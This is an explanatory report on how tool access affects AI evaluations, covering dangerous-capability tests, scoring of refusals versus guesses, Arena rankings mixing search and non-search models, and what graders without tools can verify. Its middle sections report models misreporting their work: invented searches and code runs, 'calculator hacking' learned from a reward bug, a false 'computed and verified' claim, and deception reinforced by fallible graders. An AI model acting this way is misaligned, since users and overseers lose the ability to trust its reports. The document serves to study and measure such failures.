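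Scores from assessments of dangerous capability need to be read differently, because these assessments are meant to show what a model could help someone do, such as plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and a determined attacker would give the model every tool that helps. Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that scores above 70% on the benchmark in the invented example. Model A scores 61.25% without the tool and appears safe, but it would score 77.5% if an attacker supplied the tool.

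A model's score without tools is a lower bound on what it can do, unless it memorised the test during training and so scored above its real ability. If a model passes a danger threshold without tools, the developer has good reason to act, because an attacker could also use the model without tools. A score below the threshold does not rule out the danger, because the model might score higher with tools.

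OpenAI describes its capability tests as lower bounds even when the models have some tools, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could raise scores. In its cybersecurity tests, for example, models tried to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden string of text. They had a computer with common hacking tools, but OpenAI focused on runs without browsing. The challenges were public, so a model with web access might have looked up the solutions. Leaving out browsing prevents this, but it also denies the model web access that a real attacker would have.

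Unpublished questions largely remove that conflict, because a model can search the whole web without finding the answers. OpenAI built one such set with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to test models on the unwritten know-how involved in making biological weapons. Browsing improved the results somewhat. All the tested models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. Few people have the expertise to write such questions, and the set loses its value if it leaks.

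Some threats depend partly on a model's ability to find information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is very small, and SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. But a test without search would have missed any advantage the agent had on these questions.

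A model can also stop using its tools partway through an assessment. SecureBio tested the agent through the ChatGPT product, and its behaviour appeared to change during two other sets of biology questions. It stopped running long chains of searches and code, and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's on the questions tested. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the agent was less capable than o3, without knowing that it had mostly stopped using its tools.

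The problem persists with the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model, with looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos. As part of its risk assessment, Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability.

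No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Smoother software might have raised that figure, so it too is a lower bound. Anthropic also described the model as a poor judge of how new an idea was and which technical details mattered, and it is not clear that better tools would have fixed this. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that this kind of trial would give advance warning of a model that did.

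## Refusing, guessing and inventing results when a tool is missing

A model without the tool a question requires still has to produce some reply, and its score depends partly on what kind of reply that is. If someone asks a model without web access for yesterday's closing price of a company's shares, it can respond in four main ways:

- It can admit the problem: "I can't look up current prices."
- It can answer from memory with a warning: "The last price I know of is $187, but it is probably out of date."
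- It can guess silently: "$187.20."
- It can claim to have used a tool: "I checked a financial website, and the shares closed at $187.20."

The last two replies contain the same figure, but the final one also gives the reader a false reason to trust it. Falsely claiming to have run code likewise gives the reader a false reason to trust a calculation.

### How three scoring rules rank the responses

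Suppose four models that learned the same facts in training answer the same ten questions, six of which require a search engine that none of them has. All four models get the other four questions right. For three of the search questions, they learned an answer in training, and two of those answers are still correct while one is out of date. They learned nothing useful for the last three, where guessing would produce one right answer.

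The first model declines all six questions. The second answers the three it remembers, with a warning, and declines the rest. The third answers all six without a warning. The fourth gives the same answers as the third but claims to have looked them up.

| Response to the missing tool | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong counts zero | Refusals dropped | Wrong answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
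| Admits it | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 100% | 4 points |
| Answers from memory with a warning | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 86% | 5 points |
| Guesses silently | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 4 points |
| Claims to have searched | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 4 points |

If wrong answers and refusals both count as zero, a guess can only help, so the two models that always answer score highest. If the evaluators drop refusals and divide the right answers by the number of attempts, the model that admits the problem gets a perfect score after answering only four questions. That score measures only its accuracy on the ordinary questions. The third rule gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal, which puts the model that warns in first place.

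The size of the penalty also affects when a model should answer. If a model has probability q of being right and loses p points for a wrong answer, answering gains it q − p(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than p/(1 + p). Answering therefore raises its expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right under a one-point penalty, or more than 75% under a three-point penalty. With a three-point penalty, the model that declines all six questions would win with 4 points, ahead of 3 for the one that warns and −2 for the other two.

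None of these rules separates a silent guess from an invented search, because they apply only to the final answer. To penalise a false claim to have searched, evaluators have to compare it with what the model did, for example by checking the scaffold's log of tool calls.

An answer that carries a warning can also be hard to classify. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention as deliberately withholding a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or essential caveats. A judge model could classify "$187, but probably out of date" as either an answer or an abstention. If it treated all three warned answers in the example as refusals, the second model's score would fall from 60% to 40% under the first rule and rise from 86% to 100% under the second.

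The choice of scoring rule changes which of two models ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and o4-mini hardly any. If only right answers count, o4-mini leads by two points. If refusals are excluded, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads by 46% to 24%. If each wrong answer loses a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Anyone who relies on the model's answers without checking them would be much better off with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

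Evaluators can also count refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both this score and the ordinary one for a set of biology questions, because the models sometimes withheld answers for safety reasons. In the ten-question example, the model that declined six questions would score between 40% and 100%. The range is wide because evaluators can learn little from its refusals about what it could have done with a search engine.

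Xie and colleagues report accuracy on answerable questions separately from the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Their benchmark has 1,188 questions, split equally between the two types. On average, giving nine models a search tool raised accuracy from about 56% to 69% but lowered correct abstention from about 55% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that drop. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, so the evidence that search makes models less likely to abstain is fairly weak for most of them.

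### How dropping refusals changes the sample

Dropping refusals also changes which questions the benchmark contains. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) sampled 15,000 questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025. Four open-weight models answered them without retrieval. The team removed responses containing phrases such as "as an AI", "I cannot experience" or "I don't have", which left 11,515 questions (76.8%), and then compared the remaining answers with summaries of the human replies.

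The same number of questions remained for all four models. Separate filters would be very unlikely to leave identical totals, so a disclaimer from one model probably removed the question for all of them. If so, a model that honestly said it had no childhood could remove a question on which another model had invented a childhood, and the invention would not be counted.

Krishnappa and colleagues say the removed questions were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations, so the filter's effect here had little to do with web access. On a benchmark of share prices and recent news, however, the phrase "I don't have" would often appear in answers such as "I don't have access to current data". The same filter would then remove many of the questions that require search, and the score would mostly reflect questions that can be answered without it.

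A phrase filter also removes some usable answers and keeps some responses with no usable answer. For example, it removes "I don't have today's figure, but it was $187 in June" and keeps "That information is unavailable to me".

If readers know how many questions the evaluators dropped, they can work out how much those questions could change a model's score. Suppose the evaluators keep 76.8% of a benchmark's questions and a model gets 80% of those right. Its accuracy on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 61%, if it would have got every dropped question wrong, to 85%, if it would have got them all right.

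### Broken tools and missing inputs

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce documented cases in which OpenAI's o3 invented actions it could not have performed. TechSpot reported that in one case o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. These cases show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often.

In tests for the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI gave o3 and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, tasks with something essential missing and measured how often their responses were deceptive. OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, which includes claiming to have read a web page that never loaded.

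| Test | Obstacle | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | The tools are disabled or return error codes | 61% | 11% |
| CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts | The images are missing | 87% | 9% |
| Coding | The task has an obstacle the model can't remove, such as missing network or hardware access | 47% | 17% |

In the coding test, OpenAI also compared the models on 11 types of obstacle, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive on 10 of them. Its 17% deception rate is still high for someone who relies on a coding agent's report that the work is finished.

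These rates apply to situations designed to make honest completion impossible. OpenAI also used an automated monitor to check the models' written reasoning for signs of any kind of deception in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. When tested on labeled conversations, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive responses.

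### Training that rewards admitting failure

OpenAI attributes some of this deception to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts it judges successful. If the grader is fallible, the model can learn to deceive it. Suppose a grader gives one point for a completed search task and mistakenly accepts 30% of invented results. When the search tool is broken, inventing a result scores 0.3 points on average and admitting the failure scores zero, so training makes the model more likely to invent results.

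OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on some tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't resolve. In others, OpenAI disabled the browsing tools or made them return errors. A third group left out something the request depended on, such as the image a user was asking about. Because OpenAI had created the obstacles, it knew when an admission was correct. Rewarding the model for admitting failure on any task would also have taught it to give up on tasks that were possible.

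The three tests in the table closely resemble these training tasks, so the large improvements may not extend to unfamiliar situations. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, supports that concern. It measures how often a model abstains when a question is underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable. Gpt-5-thinking scored 53% and o3 44%, a much smaller improvement than in the other tests. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the new rewards.

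### False claims about tools in the 2026 system cards

A mistaken reward can also teach a model to pretend to search. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking". In a post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI traced the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and said that calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

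OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added what appears to be the same behaviour to its deception checks, under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A calculation returns no web pages for the answer to cite. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply in users' past conversations with GPT-5.2 and used automated graders to label the results, so the checks no longer relied on deliberately broken tools. OpenAI concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories.

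Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later compared forecasts from an improved version of this method with what happened in ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their category "lying about tools" covers misstating a tool's output or inventing tool results. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
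|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Both behaviours roughly tripled from one model to the next. Lying about tools reached about one reply in 480. This rate isn't comparable to the 11% in the broken-tools test, because most ordinary conversations don't involve a failing tool and many need no tool.

The forecast for lying about tools was accurate, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute the underestimate mainly to differences between their test environment and the live product. A safety test can therefore miss false claims about a tool if it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which users encounter them.

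OpenAI found that some rates of deceptive behaviour were higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. It warned that the estimates were probably biased, and that an apparent rise in fabricated facts might result from removing personal details from the conversations. Neither model therefore continued the clear improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, although the newer checks measure something different.

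OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a case, described by the news site Forkast, in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that an equation had been "computed and verified", although it had done neither. This is a single incident, but it matters to anyone who uses such a model for research.

### When no suitable tool is available

A broken tool gives the model an error message, but if the scaffold offers no tool, the model has to infer from the list of available tools that it can't do what the user wants. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 296 requests that each required a particular tool, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" The model had no tools in one condition and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

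A judge model flagged responses that invented a tool or its output, or tried to use the irrelevant tool. The table compares standard models with versions that reason at length before answering.

| Model | No tool: standard | No tool: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: standard | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
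| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

Every model did worse with an irrelevant tool than with no tools. Qwen3-32B's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 46.6% with reasoning turned off. Some of these failures are less serious than an invented result, since an attempt to get the weather from a calculator is easy to spot in the log. Still, an evaluator who gives a model a code interpreter but no search engine can't assume that it will identify the missing tool as readily as it would with no tools.

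The effect of reasoning is less consistent. For the first two models, the reasoning version had separate training from a stronger model, which may have changed other things. The Qwen3 comparisons are cleaner because they use the same model with reasoning on and off, but the differences without tools are small. For Qwen3-8B, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four more responses out of 296.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by reinforcement learning, with and without a requirement to reason first. Its failure rate when no tool was available rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without reasoning and to 90.2% with it. They conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version's reached only 0.28, so some of the difference may come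 from more successful training in calling tools. Practice at calling tools can't be the whole explanation, because training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the failure rate.

Prompting the model to avoid such behaviour helped only slightly. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses reduced the behaviour more, but substantially lowered performance on useful tasks. All these models are small and much older than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

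A model can also invent a result when the right tool is available and working. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. It distinguishes between skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result, fabricating unsupported information and calling a tool needlessly. In 750 of the tasks, a simulated tool returns an answer that contradicts what a model would plausibly remember. If a model remembers a share price of $187 and the tool returns $312, an answer of $187 shows that the model relied on memory, even if it claims to have looked the price up. The other 250 tasks need no tool, so a model can't do well by calling one every time.

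## Human-vote rankings that mix models with and without web access

Ordinary users also grade models on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where they type any prompt, read two answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking without using reference answers. In early 2024 this ranking included both a product that could search the web and models that couldn't.

### From votes to ratings

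In each comparison, called a battle, the website sends one prompt to two models and hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor can choose either answer, call it a tie or mark both as bad.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every entry in the ranking a single rating, R, and assumes that entry X beats entry Y with this probability:

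P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400))

A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter. Two entries with equal ratings should each win half their battles against each other, and an entry with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

The formula doesn't include the prompt or the tools an entry has. Suppose 20% of visitors' prompts need current information, and model X can search but model Y can't. X wins 90% of its battles against Y on those prompts and 50% on the rest, or 58% overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5), which corresponds to a lead of 56 points. Model Z can't search but writes slightly better than Y on every kind of prompt, and it also beats Y 58% of the time. X and Z end up with the same rating, so nobody could predict from the ratings how each would compare with Y if Y gained the same search engine as X. Y would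 probably catch up with X, but Z might keep its lead on most prompts.

The method also assumes that an entry doesn't change. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group behind the website, gives this as a reason for rating versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152. LMSYS offered several possible explanations for the difference, including a change in what visitors asked. Products that search the live web fit the assumption even less well, because their answers can change from day to day even when the model stays the same.

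### Bard and Gemini Pro in January 2024

On 26 January 2024, Chatbot Arena announced that Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, had taken second place behind GPT-4 Turbo. Bard ran on the model Gemini Pro and had live internet access. Chatbot Arena also listed Gemini Pro separately, running through Google's developer API without internet access. That entry was ninth in the ranking printed in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* (2024).

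Readers could easily mistake the product's rank for the model's. Analytics India Magazine quoted the announcement, which named Bard, but summarised the news as "Google's Gemini Pro surpasses OpenAI's GPT-4". Gemini Pro without Bard's additions ranked below all three GPT-4 entries in the top ten.

Some users objected that the comparison was unfair to GPT-4. Its entries had no web access, although paying ChatGPT users could already browse with GPT-4.

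The website's rules, as LMSYS (2024) described them that March, allowed the ranking to mix open-weight models, models with public APIs, and services such as Bard or "GPT-4+browsing". There is a good case for including services, since Bard's users got the search engine along with the model. But no GPT-4 entry in the top ten of the January ranking was labelled as having browsing, so the ranking compared Google's complete product with only part of OpenAI's.

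Bard and Gemini Pro differed in more than web access, so the seven-place gap between them does not measure the effect of search. Bard had a newer version of the model, which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called Gemini Pro "scale". Google had also adapted the model to the product. When Gemini Pro first came to Bard, Google vice president Hsiao described it in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* as a "specifically tuned version". Users complained that the API entries often opened with a single sentence or word, which voters were unlikely to favor.

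Bard's rating was also less certain than those of its rivals. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) reported about 3,000 votes for Bard, against up to 30,000 for the GPT-4 models. With 3,000 votes, sampling error alone gives a rating a margin of roughly 12 points either way. That could change the order of closely rated models such as Bard and GPT-4, but is less likely to explain a gap of seven places.

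### One model, with and without search

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of search. The platform it describes opened in March 2025 as a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena website, and its visitors knew that the models could search. It collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models in its first seven weeks.

The team then ran an experiment in each arena with Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, a Google model whose search tool they could turn on and off. In the general arena, now called Text Arena, the version with search competed only against the version without it. The team hid the search version's citations there to keep them from influencing votes. In Search Arena, the version without search competed against a range of search models.

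| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 544 | 315 |
| Votes for the model with search | 143 (26%) | 126 (40%) |
| Votes for the model without search | 156 (29%) | 90 (29%) |
| Ties | 245 (45%) | 99 (31%) |
| p-value | 0.244 | 0.009 |

The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if voters had no real preference. The published p-values match the vote counts only for a one-sided test, which counts leads in one direction. A two-sided test, which counts leads in both directions, gives about 0.49 for Text Arena and 0.017 for Search Arena. Both tests support the conclusions that search made no detectable difference overall in Text Arena and that the model without search did worse in Search Arena. If a tie counts as half a win, the version with search was about 8 rating points behind in Text Arena, and the models with search were about 40 points ahead in Search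 Arena.

The Text Arena experiment is the cleaner comparison because only search differed. In Search Arena, the opponents were also different models, some weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 40 points probably understate the benefit of search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average win rate in Search Arena was 66.7% with search. Without search, it won 90 of the 216 battles that had a winner, or 42%. The difference of 25 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the effect, since the two versions may have faced different mixes of opponents and ties may count differently in the two figures.

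Citations may account for part of that difference. Miroyan and colleagues mention hiding citations only in Text Arena. If the search models displayed them in Search Arena, some voters may have responded to the links rather than to better information.

The Text Arena result also makes it less likely that web access alone lifted Bard to second place. If search gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no overall advantage on general prompts, Bard's newer model and tuning may have mattered more than its web access. But this is weak evidence about 2024, because Bard used a much older model than Gemini 2.5 Pro and visitors may have asked different questions.

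### Why the mix of prompts decides the result

Miroyan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts by type of request. For factual lookups, such as the date of an event, voters preferred the search model in both arenas (p = 0.012 in Text Arena and 0.00006 in Search Arena). They also leaned towards it when a request required combining information from several sources (p = 0.095 and 0.092, respectively). For text processing, such as translating or rewriting a passage, voters in Text Arena leaned towards the model without search (p = 0.077). Text Arena voters also declared many ties on analysis, creative writing and practical guidance.

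With eight types of request in each arena, chance alone could produce a few p-values below 0.1. Only the Search Arena result for factual lookups passes a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The apparent disadvantage of search in text processing is much less certain. The team suggests that voters liked the lists and headings in the answers from the version without search, but this formatting difference was not statistically significant either (74% of answers against 56%, p = 0.1).

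The two arenas attract different prompts. In samples of 100 prompts from each, 61% of Search Arena prompts asked for current factual information about real people, events or products, compared with 25% of Text Arena prompts. Text Arena prompts were more often requests for programming help (23% compared with 8%) or creative writing (20% compared with 5%).

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a search model wins 70% of battles on requests for current facts and 45% on everything else. Its overall win rate is then:

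- **Text Arena mix:** 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 45% = 51%
- **Search Arena mix:** 0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 45% = 60%

The same two models are nearly tied in one arena and clearly apart in the other. If only 10% of prompts asked for current facts, the search model would win 47.5% of battles and rank lower. With these win rates, the order changes when requests for current facts reach 20% of prompts. A website's ranking can therefore change if the site attracts different visitors, or if it adds a search button that changes what existing visitors ask.

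Tests with fixed prompts support the same conclusion. Turning search on raised Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions to around 90%, but lowered their scores on ArenaHard-v2, a set of difficult prompts from the general arena. A judge model graded ArenaHard-v2, so the drop may not reflect what human voters would have preferred.

### What voters reward

Accuracy on factual questions explains little of the ranking within Search Arena. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o mini with search answered 91.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search answered 90.6%, but their average win rates with voters were 29.3% and 66.7%. Most Search Arena prompts require more than one fact, so a large gap in win rates could reflect better analysis or advice. It could also reflect how the answers looked.

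Miroyan and colleagues added features of each answer, such as its length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win, after accounting for the ratings of the two systems. Longer answers tended to win (coefficient 0.334), though the effect was much smaller for factual lookups (0.156). Answers with more citations also tended to win (0.209).

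The team then checked whether the citations supported the claims attached to them. They took about 100 conversations for each of eight types of request and downloaded the cited pages. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. People checked a subset of the labels.

| Citations in the answer | Association with winning votes |
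|---|---|
| Support the claim | 0.285 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |
| Contradict the claim | No significant effect |

Citations that did not support the claim were thus associated with preference almost as strongly as those that did. Some of the irrelevant citations linked to pages that covered a related subject but didn't contain the claim. A voter who didn't open the link could not have noticed this.

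This analysis is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, so it doesn't show that irrelevant links win votes. Visitors may prefer answers with many citations because those answers cover more of what they asked. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing voters the same answer with and without the irrelevant links. King, Miroyan and Wu are less cautious in the website's own account of the findings. They write that references make answers "feel grounded" even if users don't click them, although the votes record only which answer people chose.

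The type of source also mattered slightly. Links to technology sites, community blogs and social media had small positive coefficients (0.057 to 0.073), and links to Wikipedia had a small negative one (−0.071). This does not necessarily mean that voters distrust Wikipedia. In one example about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

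Votes still carry some information about quality. When three experts judged 100 of the battles, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is expected, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted. But a preference for visible citations would be a particular problem in a mixed ranking. A model without web access has no retrieved pages to cite, so it could lose votes even on questions it answered correctly from memory. The same preference could carry over into automated grading, because developers often use human votes as the standard for judge models.

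### How Arena separates search models in 2026

Arena has published a separate ranking for search models since 6 August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In February 2026, the search ranking had 22 models, all with integrated web search, and about 248,000 votes (Arena, 2026). Additions in October 2026 included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A model can appear in both the text and search rankings, with a separate rating in each.

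The website also has a feature called Auto-Mode, which uses a classifier to choose the type of arena for each prompt and sends prompts that probably need the web to Search Arena. Visitors can switch it off and stay in Text Arena, according to Arena's help pages (2026). Auto-Mode should reduce the number of Text Arena prompts that put models without search at a disadvantage, but some will remain because some visitors will switch it off and the classifier will make mistakes.

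The listing rules don't guarantee equal tools. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still admits public services such as ChatGPT and the Gemini app, and lets the provider choose an entry's standing instructions. In some other rankings, Arena marks extra tools or scaffolding in the entry's name. An image model added in February 2026 is labeled "web-search", and some coding entries name the scaffold they use. These labels tell readers that an entry had something extra, but not how many points it added.

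Even a ranking limited to search models compares different search tools. In the 2025 data, Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 57.6% of its battles at the medium retrieval setting and 63.9% when set to retrieve more material. The two settings used the same underlying model but were rated 30 points apart. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between its settings. A high place in the search ranking may therefore reflect a better model, a better search tool or a more generous setting.

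Arena also scores search answers differently. In August 2025 it found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and made plain Bradley-Terry ratings the default for the search ranking while it studied the problem. These ratings don't correct for style, so a model can still benefit from writing longer answers. In May 2026 Arena added corrections to several rankings, including search, for two biases in battles that begin inside an ordinary chat, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation.

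Since 14 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), visitors have also been able to switch on a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Automated agents with web search check claims from a sample of battles, and the result counts for 25% by default. An answer with no checkable claims never loses the factual comparison, so a model isn't penalized there for admitting it can't look something up, though voters may still prefer the other answer. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factual accuracy and human preference, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more.

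## What a grader without web access or code execution can decide

A grader that can't browse the web or run code can still reach many verdicts reliably. It needs a tool only when the prompt, the response, the reference answer and any logs together don't settle the verdict. An evaluator can check for this by asking whether a right answer and a wrong one could look the same to the grader. For example, a grader that has only the question can't tell a right share price from a wrong one, but it can if it also has the stored price.

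Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) propose a similar standard in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* and found that the evidence a judge model receives can matter more than the choice of judge. They tested three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, on a public dataset of texts with labelled errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

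The researchers in that experiment put the sources in the prompt, so the judges didn't need a search engine. Evaluators can often do the same by collecting the evidence before grading starts.

### Five cases

A grader without tools can grade some tool-dependent tasks but not others. The table shows what it can decide in five common cases.

| What the grader has | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
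|---|---|---|
| A short factual answer and a reference answer | Whether the two match | Whether the reference answer is correct |
| A long factual report with no reference answer or sources | Whether the report answers the question and is consistent | Whether facts it doesn't already know are true |
| A program and its recorded test results | Whether the program passed those tests | Whether it works on inputs the tests don't cover |
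| A program with no test results | Whether it has errors that show up on reading | Whether a long or complicated program works |
| A claim and a link, without the linked page | Whether the claim has a citation | Whether the page supports the claim |

A grader without web access can accurately grade answers about short facts when it has a reliable reference answer, even if the facts are recent. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested AI agents on deaths and changes of office that happened after every tested model's training data ended. A judge model using fixed criteria gave the same label as a human on 794 of 800 sampled responses. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a judge had both the current and the outdated answer to each question, and it matched the final human label on 185 of 200 responses (92.5%). That is a good result, given that the two human annotators agreed on only 76% of those responses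 before resolving their differences.

Even with a correct reference answer, a model judge can be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on legal questions with human verdicts and found 88.3% agreement. In most of the disagreements, people accepted an answer that the judge rejected, for example because it was consistent with the facts but lacked detail. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted. Web search would probably not have helped, since the judge already had the official answer.

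In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The problem is much greater for a long report without sources, which may contain dozens of statements that a judge can't check without similar evidence.

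The evidence can be short as long as it is the right material. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. A plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

A reference answer is also a poor substitute for sources when many different answers would be acceptable. On news summaries, a judge that had a correct reference summary but no article did no better than one with neither. Giving the judge the article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, avoids this problem by having its judge check answers against evidence from a fixed date instead of a reference answer.

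A grader can tell from a test log whether a program passed its tests, if the evaluator's own software ran the tests and wrote the log. A model's statement that "all tests pass" is not enough, because models sometimes claim to have run code when they haven't.

Without test results, a grader can reject some programs but can rarely be confident that a program works. One clear error is enough to reject a program, and a careful reader may notice one, such as a division by zero when a list is empty. To accept a program, the grader has to work out what it does on every kind of input, which is feasible only for short programs. The jumping fault in Cookie-Bench's Super Mario game, for example, was found only by playing the game.

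A grader that has only a link can't tell whether the page supports the claim. An evaluator can solve this by saving the page, as Miroyan and colleagues did when they downloaded cited pages for a judge to read. A saved copy also shows what the page contained when the model answered, even if the live page has changed since.

### When a record misleads the judge

Extra information can make a judge worse if it is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited RFCs, a series of documents that includes many of the internet's technical standards. Some answers cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

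For 24 of the faulty answers, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the record listed the old document as still in force. The table shows how many of these faults each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini could identify almost every fault from the documents, but it missed nearly all of them when the incomplete record contradicted the documents. A simple program that looked up each document in that record would have caught none of the 24 faults, and Gemini and Gemma did barely better when they had the record.

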